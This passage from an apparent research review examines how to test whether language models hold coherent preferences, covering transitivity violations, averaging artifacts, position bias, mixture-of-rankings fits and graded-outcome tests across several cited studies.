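In the top row, the model ranks the kayak first with one wording and last with the other. Each wording gives a ranking, but the averaged majorities form a cycle. The same averaging removes a violation of the triangle inequality, which sets a limit of 1. One wording gives 0.2 + 0.9 − 0 = 1.1, while the average gives 0.55 + 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.85. In the bottom row, two opposite cycles average to a ranking that satisfies all four transitivity conditions.

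If the choices under each wording pass the mixture test, their average passes too. A mixture of rankings produces the choices under each wording, so averaging the choice probabilities amounts to averaging the weights on the rankings, and the new weights still add up to 1. Geometrically, the linear ordering polytope is convex, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Two points outside it can also have a midpoint inside, so choices that fail the test under every wording can pass once averaged. A failure by the averaged choices therefore shows that the choices under at least one prompt fail too, but a pass shows little about any single prompt.

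The set of choice probabilities that satisfy weak transitivity is not convex. It consists of one block for each ranking, and averaging points from different blocks can produce a cycle. Each block is itself convex, so averaging preserves weak transitivity if the majority choices are the same under every prompt.

Averaging breaks moderate transitivity more easily. Two unequal-noise Thurstone models can give the probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z, and x over z as (0.9, 0.6, 0.62) and (0.6, 0.9, 0.62). Both rank x above y above z. Their average is (0.75, 0.75, 0.62), which violates moderate transitivity, so no unequal-noise Thurstone model can fit it exactly. A researcher who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that this kind of model does not describe the choices.

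Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues reported that people violated weak transitivity in a perceptual task, and attributed this to people's estimates of one option changing with the options around it. In a 2016 letter, *Reported violations of rationality may be aggregation artifacts*, Davis-Stober, Park and colleagues objected that the violations might come from pooling different types of trial. They suggested that a model in which people evaluate each option independently could explain the data. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) replied in *Reply to Davis-Stober et al* that this analysis was misleading, and presented further evidence for their original finding. The top two rows of the table show that pooling can produce such violations in principle, but whether it did so in a particular experiment depends on the results for each type of trial.

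According to *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences*, a group whose members all satisfy one theory can collectively appear to satisfy a competing one, and neither large samples nor replications can detect this. Using a language model's exact output probabilities does not solve the problem either, because an average of exact values can be just as misleading as an average of estimates.

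### A position habit with three options

A habit of choosing by position can create a ranking, as it may have done for Grok's moral choices, but it can also look like a cycle or indifference. If a model always picks the first option, the results depend entirely on how the researcher orders the options in each question.

| Arrangement | p(kayak, horse) | p(horse, ten dollars) | p(kayak, ten dollars) | Apparent preference |
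|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak before horse before ten dollars | 1 | 1 | 1 | A perfect ranking |
| The reverse in every pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | The opposite ranking |
| As in the top row, but ten dollars before kayak | 1 | 1 | 0 | A perfect cycle |
| Both orders, averaged | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Indifference |

If the researcher picks one order at random for each pair, this model will produce a cycle a quarter of the time, as would a model that chose answers at random. Averaging over both orders is better than using only one.

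Averaging over presentation orders also recovers the preference order of a model that has real preferences and a fixed bias toward one position. Suppose an equal-noise utility model describes the choices, except that the first position adds a bonus b to an option's utility. If x has a utility advantage of d over y, the model chooses x with probability F(d + b) when x comes first and F(d − b) when it comes second. If the noise is symmetric, the average of these probabilities is above one half exactly when d is above zero, so the averaged majorities follow the utilities however large b is.

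The averaged percentages are less reliable, because the bonus pulls them towards 50%. Suppose a model would choose the kayak over the horse 90% of the time without the bonus, which is odds of 9 to 1, and being listed first multiplies an option's odds by 9. The model will then choose the kayak 98.8% of the time when it is listed first and 50% when it is listed second, for an average of 74%. This matters little if the bonus is the same for every pair, since larger utility differences still produce larger majorities. If the bonus varies between pairs, one pair may have a smaller majority only because its bonus is larger.

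*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses experiments in which language models chose between texts written by people and by models. Llama 3.1 70B chose by position in 72% of comparisons involving product descriptions it had written, and in 26% of those involving other models' descriptions. After averaging over both orders, Llama seemed to favour its own descriptions about 20 percentage points less than those of other models. Among choices that stayed the same in both orders, it favoured its own descriptions 2 points more.

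*DIAL* (2026) gives a condition for estimating the position bonus without showing every pair in both orders, assuming a Bradley–Terry model with a constant bonus. The comparisons must include a loop around which the order effects do not cancel out. The simplest such loop is one pair shown in both orders. If every question compares a gift with a sum of money and lists the gift first, no loop meets the condition, and a habit of choosing the first option cannot be distinguished from a preference for gifts.

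Asking about the kayak, the horse and the ten dollars in the same list order meets the condition, but the estimate then relies heavily on the Bradley–Terry assumption that odds multiply. An agent that prefers the three options in list order, with errors in 20% of choices, would choose the first option 80% of the time in every pair. Fitting the model to these choices would yield a pure position habit and no preferences. Swapping the options in each pair would distinguish the agent's preferences from a position habit.

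### Order effects as a sign of indifference

In an appendix to *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues defend averaging by arguing that order effects express indifference. A model that must answer "A" or "B" but has no preference might use one letter as a placeholder. Averaging over both orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split, which the utility model represents as near-equal utilities. In the uncertain pairs they examined, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B".

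As evidence, they report that across many language models, utilities fitted to choices from both orders predict held-out choices markedly better than utilities fitted without this averaging. They also describe GPT-4o's choices between a car and various sums of money. It always takes the car at $1,000 and always takes the money at $10,000. At $3,000, it answers "A" in both orders, choosing whichever option is listed first.

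Position cannot account for most of GPT-4o's choices. If it always answers "A" for a pair, averaging over both orders gives a confidence of 50%. Its average confidence was 90.3%, so such pairs can make up at most 19% of the total. Mazeika and colleagues also found that order effects became rarer in larger models. The dispute is therefore mainly about close comparisons, including those that determine exchange rates.

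Averaging would improve the fit for these comparisons whether the models were indifferent or had real but weak preferences that their position habit overrode, so the better fit does not show indifference. In both cases, position adds variation that the utilities cannot predict, and averaging removes it. Finding the order effects mostly in close pairs would not be surprising, because *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is strongest when the options are close in quality.

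The car example has the same problem. Suppose a model values the car at $4,000, but picks the option listed first, "A", whenever the more valuable option is worth less than one and a half times the other. It will choose the car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car, as GPT-4o did. At $3,000 it will answer "A" in both orders, so averaging would record a tie even though the model prefers the car.

### Letting the model call a tie

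If a model chooses by position because it is indifferent, it should stop doing so when it can call the options equal. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four language models as judges. The judges compared summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, seeing each pair in both orders, with the article either before or after the summaries. When they had to pick a summary, they chose the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout.

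Adding an "Equal" option reduced these reversals in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, as the indifference account predicts. But in six of the eight, the judges' answers changed with the order more often overall, because they frequently answered "Equal" in one order and picked a summary in the other. When GPT-5-mini was the judge and the article came first, reversals fell from 27% to 13% of pairs, but the model answered "Equal" in only one order for another 26%.

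DeepSeek V3.1 is a clearer counterexample. It answered "Equal" for only one of its 2,400 pairs across the two layouts, yet with the article first, offering that option raised its reversal rate from 53% to 70%. Perhaps DeepSeek tends to ignore such options, but the lack of an "Equal" option does not explain its reversals.

The direction of the bias also depended on the layout. In seven of the eight combinations, the judges favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary in one layout and the second in the other. A placeholder for indifference could vary in this way, but how the model processes nearby text seems a more natural explanation.

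Indifference still seems to explain some of the disagreement between orders. When the judges first wrote an analysis of the summaries on each of four criteria, such as fluency, and could then answer "Equal", they gave that answer in both orders for 51% to 67% of comparisons. Disagreement between the orders fell by 44% to 65% compared with judging each criterion without the analysis or the "Equal" option. Many forced choices between similar summaries may therefore hide a judgement that the two are equally good.

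### Small improvements

A model that has no preference between two options may be unable to compare them, rather than indifferent in the sense that utility models require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses Joseph Raz's example of a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be.

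The same test could work for GPT-4o. If it prefers $3,100 to $3,000, and $3,000 is exactly as good as the car, then it should prefer $3,100 to the car. If it cannot compare money with cars in this range, an extra $100 may make no difference. The amounts Mazeika and colleagues report are too far apart to tell which is true, because each is at least three times the one before. GPT-4o might switch from the car to the money at a single point near $3,000, or it might answer "A" in both orders for every amount from $1,100 to $9,000.

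A researcher would first need to check that GPT-4o chooses $3,100 over $3,000 in both orders. That would show that $100 outweighs its position habit, at least between sums of money. If it still answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,100 and the car, exact indifference with a constant position bonus could not explain its choices.

Incomparability would be only one of the remaining explanations. *The small improvement argument* (2008) points out that the test cannot distinguish it from vagueness about what counts as better. The comparison might also be hard, as it was for the child who still hesitated between a bicycle and a pony when the bicycle came with a bell. In that case, position might influence the choice between money and a car more than the choice between two sums of money. Raising the amount in small steps would at least show how wide the range is. A range of $50 would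 hardly matter to an estimated exchange rate, but a range of several thousand dollars would make any single figure misleading.

Choices involving other options can help show whether a model is indifferent between two options or unable to compare them. If it is indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should prefer an option to both if it prefers that option to either. If it cannot compare them, it might prefer a slightly better car to the original car yet still be unable to compare the better car with $3,000. In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) argue that choices may distinguish indifference from inability to compare in this way, and they build a theory of choice that does not assume complete preferences.

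### What forced choice hides

Danan explains in *Dissertation Abstract* that choices reveal preferences straightforwardly only if we assume that the preferences are complete. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have "preferential gaps", but their prompt gives the model no way to report one. After averaging, a 50–50 result could mean that the model values the options equally, that it cannot compare them, or that its habit of choosing by position outweighed a weak preference. The utility model gives the two options nearly equal utilities in all three cases.

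Many models don't pick either option when they are allowed to answer in other ways. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". These two answers made up 48% to 100% of the replies, depending on the model. Gemma 3 4B mostly answered "Equal Preference", which fits a utility function with ties. Qwen 3 8B mostly answered "Depends", which suggests that the question left out information that the choice depends on.

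*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) applied a similar test to the comparison of human lives across countries. When GPT-4o rated its preference on a five-point scale, it chose the neutral midpoint for every pair of the 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, its answers produced a hierarchy of countries. This casts doubt on the claim that the exchange rates reveal deeply held values, but it also fits poorly with the idea that indifferent models choose by position. The experiment presented each pair in both orders, so choosing by position alone would have given every country the same average score. GPT-4o's forced answers seem to have depended on the countries, even though it reported no preference between them on the five-point scale. The experiment used only three repetitions, so some of the differences may be noise.

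A neutral answer is not conclusive either, since developers may have trained GPT-4o to state that all lives have equal value. Models can also miss incomparability. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a list of someone's preferences and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. When the list did not settle the question, the models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they got matched questions with definite answers right. A low rate of abstention is therefore weak evidence that a model's own preferences are complete.

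### Results for each prompt and order

Averages are still useful for predicting what a model will choose across many prompts. But to support a claim about coherence, a study should also report the rate of cycles, the result of any mixture test and the held-out accuracy of the fitted utilities separately for each prompt and each presentation order. Fitting the utilities to one order and testing them on the other would be especially informative, because a position habit that raised accuracy within one order would lower it on the other.

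Mazeika and colleagues did part of this for wording. They fitted separate utilities to GPT-4o's answers in seven languages, with several phrasings of the question and with different option labels, and the results correlated strongly. This is good evidence that the broad ranking does not depend on one prompt. Like held-out accuracy, these correlations are less informative about close comparisons.

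*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) shows why a study should also report how many choices change. In two sets of comparisons between political statements, swapping the order of the statements changed the winner in about 9% of pairs. Repeating identical questions changed it in only 1.4%, so most of the reversals were not random variation. Yet scores fitted to the two orders correlated at 0.982. Order had little effect on the overall scale, but the correlation alone would not reveal how many individual choices it changed.

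Reporting results separately for each prompt also makes it easier to tell whether a model has several rankings or the researcher has combined several prompts. Chawla and colleagues address this problem with controls that keep the prompt fixed.

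## Evidence for several rankings within one model

Chawla and colleagues tested whether a language model's inconsistent choices come from several rankings instead of a single noisy one. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. Two tasks had correct answers. The models had to say which of two US cities has more people and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two tasks called for judgement. The models had to pick the funnier of two jokes and decide which of two pedestrians a runaway car should kill. The pedestrians came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people judged such dilemmas, and differed in features such as age, sex, social status and whether they were crossing legally.

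Each model compared all 1,225 pairs of the fifty items under four system prompts and in both presentation orders, for eight conditions in total. For the jokes, two of the prompts described the model as a professional comedian and two did not. The options were labelled with random letters, and each model answered repeatedly in each condition.

### Violations of strong transitivity

Chawla and colleagues began by measuring how far the choices fell short of strong transitivity. They ordered the items by average win rate. For any three items x, y and z in that order, the shortfall is

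max(p(x,y), p(y,z)) − p(x,z)

or zero if this is negative. Bob's adviser, with choice probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, has a shortfall of 0.2. The test statistic is the average over all 19,600 sets of three items.

Sampling error alone produces some shortfall, so the study compared each result with 1,000 simulated data sets. In the simulations, the probability of choosing x over y depends only on the gap between their average win rates. It rises with that gap, following the increasing curve that best fits the model's real choices. The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one in nearly every combination of model and task.

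Pooling different prompts could have caused the excess, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each of the eight conditions. Their table covers 27 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and all 27 had a significant excess in every condition. The median excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to 9 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. So differences between the prompts, or between the two orders, cannot explain all the violations.

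The letters that label the options might account for some of the cycles. In the published procedure, the software draws two letters for each pair and keeps them for all the answers in a condition. Suppose a model has no preference among three jokes and always picks the letter that comes first in the alphabet. Each pair then has a random but consistent winner, and the three winners form a cycle a quarter of the time. Chawla and colleagues did not repeat the test with the letters held fixed, though they note that researchers could.

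The simulations also only approximate equal-noise models, in which choice probabilities depend on gaps in utility, not gaps in win rate. Two pairs of jokes could have the same utility gap, with one pair among many similar jokes and the other far above the rest. In the first pair, the better joke also does better against the many close rivals. In the second, both jokes beat nearly every rival, so their win rates are closer. Chawla and colleagues argue that the approximation holds when utilities are close together, but they do not report how often the test would wrongly reject choices from an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

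### What the test rules out

Failing even a perfectly calibrated test of strong transitivity would rule out only some models of choice with a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity, and they include Thurstone's model and the study by Mazeika and colleagues among their targets. Their claim about random utility models is true if every option has the same amount of noise. But Mazeika and colleagues fitted the unequal-noise Thurstone model, which guarantees only moderate transitivity. Savage's child, choosing among the pony and the two bicycles, would also fail the test despite having only one ranking. The test therefore does not support Chawla and colleagues' conclusion that the choices are intransitive "in ways no single global ordering can explain".

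Cycles among majority choices would be better evidence, because no single ranking with error rates below one half can produce them. In an example from Chawla and colleagues, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. The paper does not report how often such cycles occur within a single condition. Its appendix lists weak transitivity among its measures, but the table of results gives only strong transitivity and a measure called MST. MST here refers to the Bradley–Terry rule that odds multiply, not to moderate transitivity.

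### Fitting several noisy rankings

To see whether several rankings would describe the choices better, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models. At each choice, the agent draws one component k with probability πₖ. It then tosses a fair coin with probability αₖ, and otherwise chooses according to that component's utilities θₖ:

p(x,y) = Σₖ πₖ · [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · F(θₖ(x) − θₖ(y))]

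Here F is the logistic function. Suppose one component, with weight 0.6, puts the kayak 2 units above the horse, and the other, with weight 0.4, puts it 1 unit below. If each chooses between them with equal probability 10% of the time, the components choose the kayak with probabilities 0.84 and 0.29, and the mixture chooses it with probability 0.62.

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) argues that letting utilities vary between choices is "not conceptually warranted" for a single language model, because each answer is an independent draw from one distribution. However, that distribution could itself be a mixture, as it would be for Jim's adviser if she moved to a random building before each question.

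Chawla and colleagues summarise the weights πₖ with an effective number of components, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ). Two equal weights give 2, and weights of 90% and 10% give 1.4. An asterisk in this table marks a fit that converged poorly.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
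| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

Fitting the same model to people's answers to the moral dilemmas gives three components, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15% (an effective number of 2.57). The largest gives priority to children and pregnant women at the expense of executives and criminals. The second largest gives priority to doctors and executives instead. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembles the largest human component, with a rank correlation of 0.68, and has almost no correlation with the smallest.

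The human components could be groups of people who disagree with one another, but the components within one language model would have to be different ways of answering on different occasions. Some of these are hard to interpret as moral outlooks. For example, in one of Gemma 3 12B's components, the model spares a pregnant woman but sacrifices a child in a stroller.

### How far to trust the components

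The mixture fits lack the controls that made the earlier test persuasive. Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixtures to answers pooled over all four prompts and both orders. If a model ranked jokes one way as a comedian and another way without that role, the fit could find two components of equal weight, even though the model had only one ranking for each prompt. GPT-OSS 20B's effective numbers were 1.99 on half-lives and 2.00 on jokes, which is what two nearly equal components would give. That may be a coincidence, but separate fits for each prompt and order would settle whether it is. Researchers could also include position in the mixture model, using the comparison-specific covariates that *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* describes.

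The number of components is also a poor guide to how far choices depart from a single equal-noise ranking. A single Bradley–Terry component always satisfies strong transitivity, even with coin tosses added. Yet OLMo 3 7B's choices about half-lives, where the fit found one component, had a median excess shortfall of 7.7 points within conditions. GPT-OSS 20B's moral choices had an excess of only 2.6 points, though the fit found almost four components. The fitted mixture does not explain OLMo's violations, but habits of choosing particular letters, or pairs that are hard to compare, might.

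Two of the effective numbers, 4.89 and 4.86, are close to the cap of five. Fitting the choices may take more than five components, or the choices may not come from a small set of distinct rankings.

Chawla and colleagues tested the fitting method by simulating choices from known mixtures and trying to recover the components. They report good recovery with up to four components, although the simulations described in the appendix used one, two, three or five. In an example with five, the method recovered the largest component well but was less accurate for the small ones. It failed when there were many similar components or when most of the choices were coin tosses. All the simulated choices came from the mixture model, so the simulations do not show how many components the method would find in choices from a different model, such as an unequal-noise Thurstone model.

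The components would be more credible if there were evidence about which answers belong together. Zhang and colleagues point out that many earlier methods for separating mixtures use groups of comparisons known to come from the same type of user. Chawla and colleagues have no such groups, because each answer comes from a separate query, and they acknowledge that the components have no independent validation.

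The paper reports that two models with different overall rankings, such as DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, can share similar components on the moral dilemmas. But one model has about five components and the other has four, so some of the roughly 20 possible pairs would probably look similar by chance.

### Predictions for new pairs

The strongest evidence for the mixture is that it often predicts choices between new pairs better than a single ranking does. Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups, fitted the models to four groups and predicted the choice probabilities in the fifth. They scored the models by the squared error of the predicted probabilities, which is more informative than the share of pairs whose majority choice was predicted correctly. The mixture matched or beat both an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and one with coin tosses in most cases. The gains were largest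 for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

Overfitting is unlikely to explain these gains, since the fitting did not use the test pairs. The result shows that a single equal-noise ranking misses some regular pattern in the choices. But both alternatives satisfy strong transitivity, so any model that relaxes this condition might also have done better. An unequal-noise Thurstone model would have been an obvious comparison, with 98 free parameters for 50 items to the mixture's 254. Neither alternative allows for correlated noise either, and Chawla and colleagues list among their limitations that they cannot separate correlated noise from multiple rankings.

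The paper attributes the small gains on jokes and city populations to those fits being nearly single-component, but its table contradicts this. Five of the seven models had an effective number of components of at least 1.6 on jokes, and four had at least 2.1 on city populations. On these tasks, the method often found several components that did little to improve predictions.

### Several rankings of facts

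Cities have only one correct order by population, so several rankings of them cannot represent different values. Chawla and colleagues attribute these components to persistent confusion about particular items. For example, Denver is the 19th largest city in the country, but DeepSeek-R1 14B puts it third among the 50 cities in two components, with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the model's largest component.

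But one ranking with unequal noise could also describe a model that is unsure mainly about Denver. One noisy ranking and several rankings predict different win rates. Suppose Denver is third on 41% of occasions and 41st on the rest, while the other cities stay in place. It would beat each city ranked between those positions about 41% of the time, whatever that city's size. If Denver instead had one very noisy value, its win rate would rise steadily as the other city got smaller. The existing data could show which pattern is closer.

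The method also finds several components on factual questions, so finding them on moral questions is not by itself evidence that a model has several sets of values. The model might have two moral outlooks, or it might be confused about how to treat an executive crossing illegally. To support the first reading, a component's ranking should follow the same principle for pedestrians who were not used to fit the component.

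### Better predictions and failed exact tests

In *Do large language models rank moral values*, Wasson and colleagues found little evidence that models draw on several transitive rankings. Only 13 of their 60 sets of moral choices fitted a mixture of rankings exactly. But a mixture can fail an exact test and still approximate the choices much better than the alternatives.

Suppose a model chooses x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time, and x over z 75% of the time. No mixture of rankings can produce these figures, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.75 = 1.05, and this total cannot exceed 1 for a mixture of rankings. This table shows how close each kind of model can come to these figures, measured by squared error.

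| Model | p(x,y) | p(y,z) | p(x,z) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of rankings | 88.3% | 88.3% | 76.7% | 1.7 points |
| Unequal-noise Thurstone | 90% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 6.1 points |
| Bradley–Terry with coin tosses | 85% | 85% | 85% | 7.1 points |

Here Wasson and colleagues would record a failure, while Chawla and colleagues would find that the mixture predicts best.

The difference may also arise partly because Chawla and colleagues pooled answers from eight conditions before fitting mixtures, while Wasson and colleagues tested one prompt and one order at a time, with exact probabilities. Pooling may have made a mixture fit better, as averaging did in Wasson and colleagues' data.

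Testing the triangle inequality would connect the two studies. Coin tosses and Bradley–Terry choices are both mixtures of exact rankings, so the model that Chawla and colleagues fitted cannot violate the inequality, however many components it has. They could check whether the observed choices satisfy it for all 19,600 sets of three items, separately for each prompt and order and with an allowance for sampling error. Frequent large violations would show that the mixture is only an approximation. Finding none would be some evidence for the mixture, although larger sets of items might still reveal violations.

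### Modelling cycles directly

Choices that no mixture of rankings can produce need a different kind of model. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) divides a set of preferences into a ranking part, in which each option has a score, and a cyclic part. The paper develops this method for comparisons with a measured margin, such as football results, and only sketches its extension to binary choices.

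In that extension, the log odds of each choice are the sum of the two parts. Suppose the ranking part gives log odds of 1 for x over y, 1 for y over z and 2 for x over z. A cyclic part of strength c then adds c to the first two and subtracts c from the third.

| c | p(x,y) | p(y,z) | p(x,z) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 88% | Bradley–Terry choices |
| 0.4 | 80% | 80% | 83% | Strong transitivity still holds |
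| 1 | 88% | 88% | 73% | A ranking, but strong transitivity and the triangle inequality fail |
| 3 | 98% | 98% | 27% | A cycle |

Preferences can therefore have a cyclic part without forming a cycle. Singh and Davidov distinguish cyclicality, which depends on the sizes of preferences, from intransitivity, which depends only on their directions. In their companion paper, *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026), they test whether the cyclic part is zero, so a significant result can come from perfectly transitive preferences.

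They illustrate the model with the 2022–23 season of football's English Premier League, using the difference in expected goals (a measure of the chances each team created) as the margin. A ranking alone fitted poorly, and their preferred model added three cyclic parts. One makes Aston Villa stronger than Brighton, Brighton stronger than West Ham, and West Ham stronger than Aston Villa. Another changes the expected margins between Manchester City, Leicester and Leeds but creates no cycle. It cuts City's advantage over Leicester from about 1.5 goals to 0.4, raises their advantage over Leeds from about 1.7 to 2.7, and turns Leicester's slight edge over Leeds into a disadvantage of 0.9. Each pair of teams met only twice, so the choice of cyclic parts is uncertain, and another standard selection method found none.

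For 50 items, the ranking part has 49 free parameters and the cyclic part has 1,176, which together are enough to fit any set of choice probabilities perfectly. Singh and Davidov therefore look for the fewest cycles that describe the data. It would be useful to test a statistical model with a ranking and a few cycles against the mixture on Chawla and colleagues' held-out data. If it predicted better than the mixture, the case for several coherent rankings would be weaker.

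### Personas within one model

Personas are a possible source of several rankings within one model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that language models learn to simulate many characters from their training text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users normally meet. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that each persona has broadly coherent beliefs and values and corresponds to a stable region in the model's internal activations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) mapped the activations of three open models as they played 275 roles, and located the default Assistant among those roles.

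This work makes it plausible that one model can produce several rankings when different prompts call up different characters. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis, that models encode distinct value profiles for different populations. It proposes finding a persona's profile by searching for the most coherent set of answers for that persona. But if later training concentrates a model on the Assistant, as Marks and colleagues suggest, repeated answers to one prompt should mostly reflect a single character.

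*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) sampled written replies from 21 models and surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, with results consistent with that expectation. People differed widely in the values they preferred, while every model leaned towards secular and self-expressive ones. These are broad cultural dimensions, so a model could still be inconsistent about which pedestrian to save.

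Persona effects can also depend on the prompt's wording. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured the shift in a model's forced choices. They also estimated how further training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect. After they reworded the prompts, fresh estimates predicted answers to new questions better than rescaled old ones did in all six pairs of models they tested. A set of values that appears under one persona prompt may therefore change when another prompt describes the same persona differently.

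Personas can explain differences between prompts more easily than differences between repeated answers to one prompt. A model that answers without reasoning first, such as Qwen 2.5 14B, computes the same probabilities every time it receives the same prompt, so it cannot adopt one persona on one call and another on the next. If several rankings are used to explain such a model's answers to one prompt, they can only be a way of describing those probabilities.

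DeepSeek-R1 14B is different because it writes out its reasoning before answering, and random sampling can lead that reasoning to different considerations. One reply might focus on the pedestrians' ages and another on who was breaking the law. Chawla and colleagues suggest analysing this reasoning to validate their components. If replies that mention age followed one ranking across many pairs, and replies that mention the law followed another, that would be much more direct evidence of several rankings than the choice probabilities are.

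## Whether the fitted ranking extends to new cases and to behaviour

If a language model chooses a kayak over a horse because it values kayaks, it should also choose a better kayak over the same horse. It should give the same answer when the question is reworded, put a higher price on the kayak than on the horse, and perhaps try harder at a task when a kayak is the prize. A utility function that fits one list of options in one format does not guarantee any of this, so researchers have to test each one separately.

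### Statements that differ by degree

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the equivalent of the better kayak. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, with the original as the fourth of seven tiers. The versions had to differ in the quality of one thing, not its amount. The instructions give "poor-quality generator" to "excellent generator" as a good example and one generator to five as a bad one. The tiers might run from a generator that barely works (tier 1) through an ordinary one (tier 4) to an excellent one (tier 7).

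OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders, and Ajayi and colleagues kept 100. For each of these, GPT-5.5 had put all seven tiers in the intended order and chosen the higher tier in at least 95% of direct comparisons.

The test then compared each tier with the same 30 statements, 20 times per statement, with half the trials in each presentation order. Each combination of a ladder and a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates, one per tier, which should never fall as the tier rises. For example, if tier 4 wins 50% of the time and tier 5 wins only 48%, the curve fails even if it rises at every other step. Each model has 3,000 such curves.

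Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the curves never fell, and the rest violated the expected order at least once. The table gives the share that never fell for the six models tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
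| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

The falls contradict the models' own preferences as well as the researchers' ordering. When models compared two tiers of one ladder directly, they chose the higher one 91% to 99% of the time. If a model always chooses tier 5 over tier 4, the triangle inequality requires tier 5 to win at least as often as tier 4 against any third statement. The models also answered at temperature zero, so they should nearly always give the same answer to the same prompt. A fall therefore usually means that an answer flipped in at least one presentation order, completing a cycle in which the model chooses tier 5 over tier 4, tier 4 over the comparison statement, and the comparison statement over tier 5.

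Such flips need not be common to produce these failure rates. A curve has six steps and fails if any of them goes down, so if each step independently had about an 8% chance of going down, 40% of curves would fail. For each curve, Ajayi and colleagues also found the closest curve that moves in only one direction, and it explained 93% of the variation on average. With seven random values, it would explain about half on average at most.

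They also fitted a model to 80% of the pairs to predict choices from the tier and the comparison statement, then tested it on the rest. Given one answer that favoured the ladder statement and one that did not, it ranked them correctly 92% of the time, compared with 66% when the tiers were shuffled. So the language models respond to degree in new pairs, but not reliably from one tier to the next.

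One problem with the main measure is that it counts flat curves as passes. A model that always answered "A" would produce a 50% win rate at every tier and score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but only 58.0% of its curves rose significantly, so at least 22% passed without a clear rise. Some flat curves are reasonable, since even a bad generator should win every comparison with an asteroid strike. But a model whose answers rarely depend on the tier has fewer chances to fail, which makes scores hard to compare between models.

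Reasoning raised the scores of five of the six models in the table, including GPT-5.4 Nano's by 33 points, but lowered GLM-4.5's by 9 points. Size had no consistent effect. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. This doesn't fit well with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that coherence rises with capability. But three models from one family are weak evidence about size, and Ajayi and colleagues point out that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones.

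Ajayi and colleagues also report large differences between topics, which they attribute to real disagreement about values in the training text. Models with reasoning scored 89% on life and species (four of the 100 ladders), 43% on religion (one ladder) and 39% on personal freedom (three ladders). With so few ladders per topic, the evidence is very limited.

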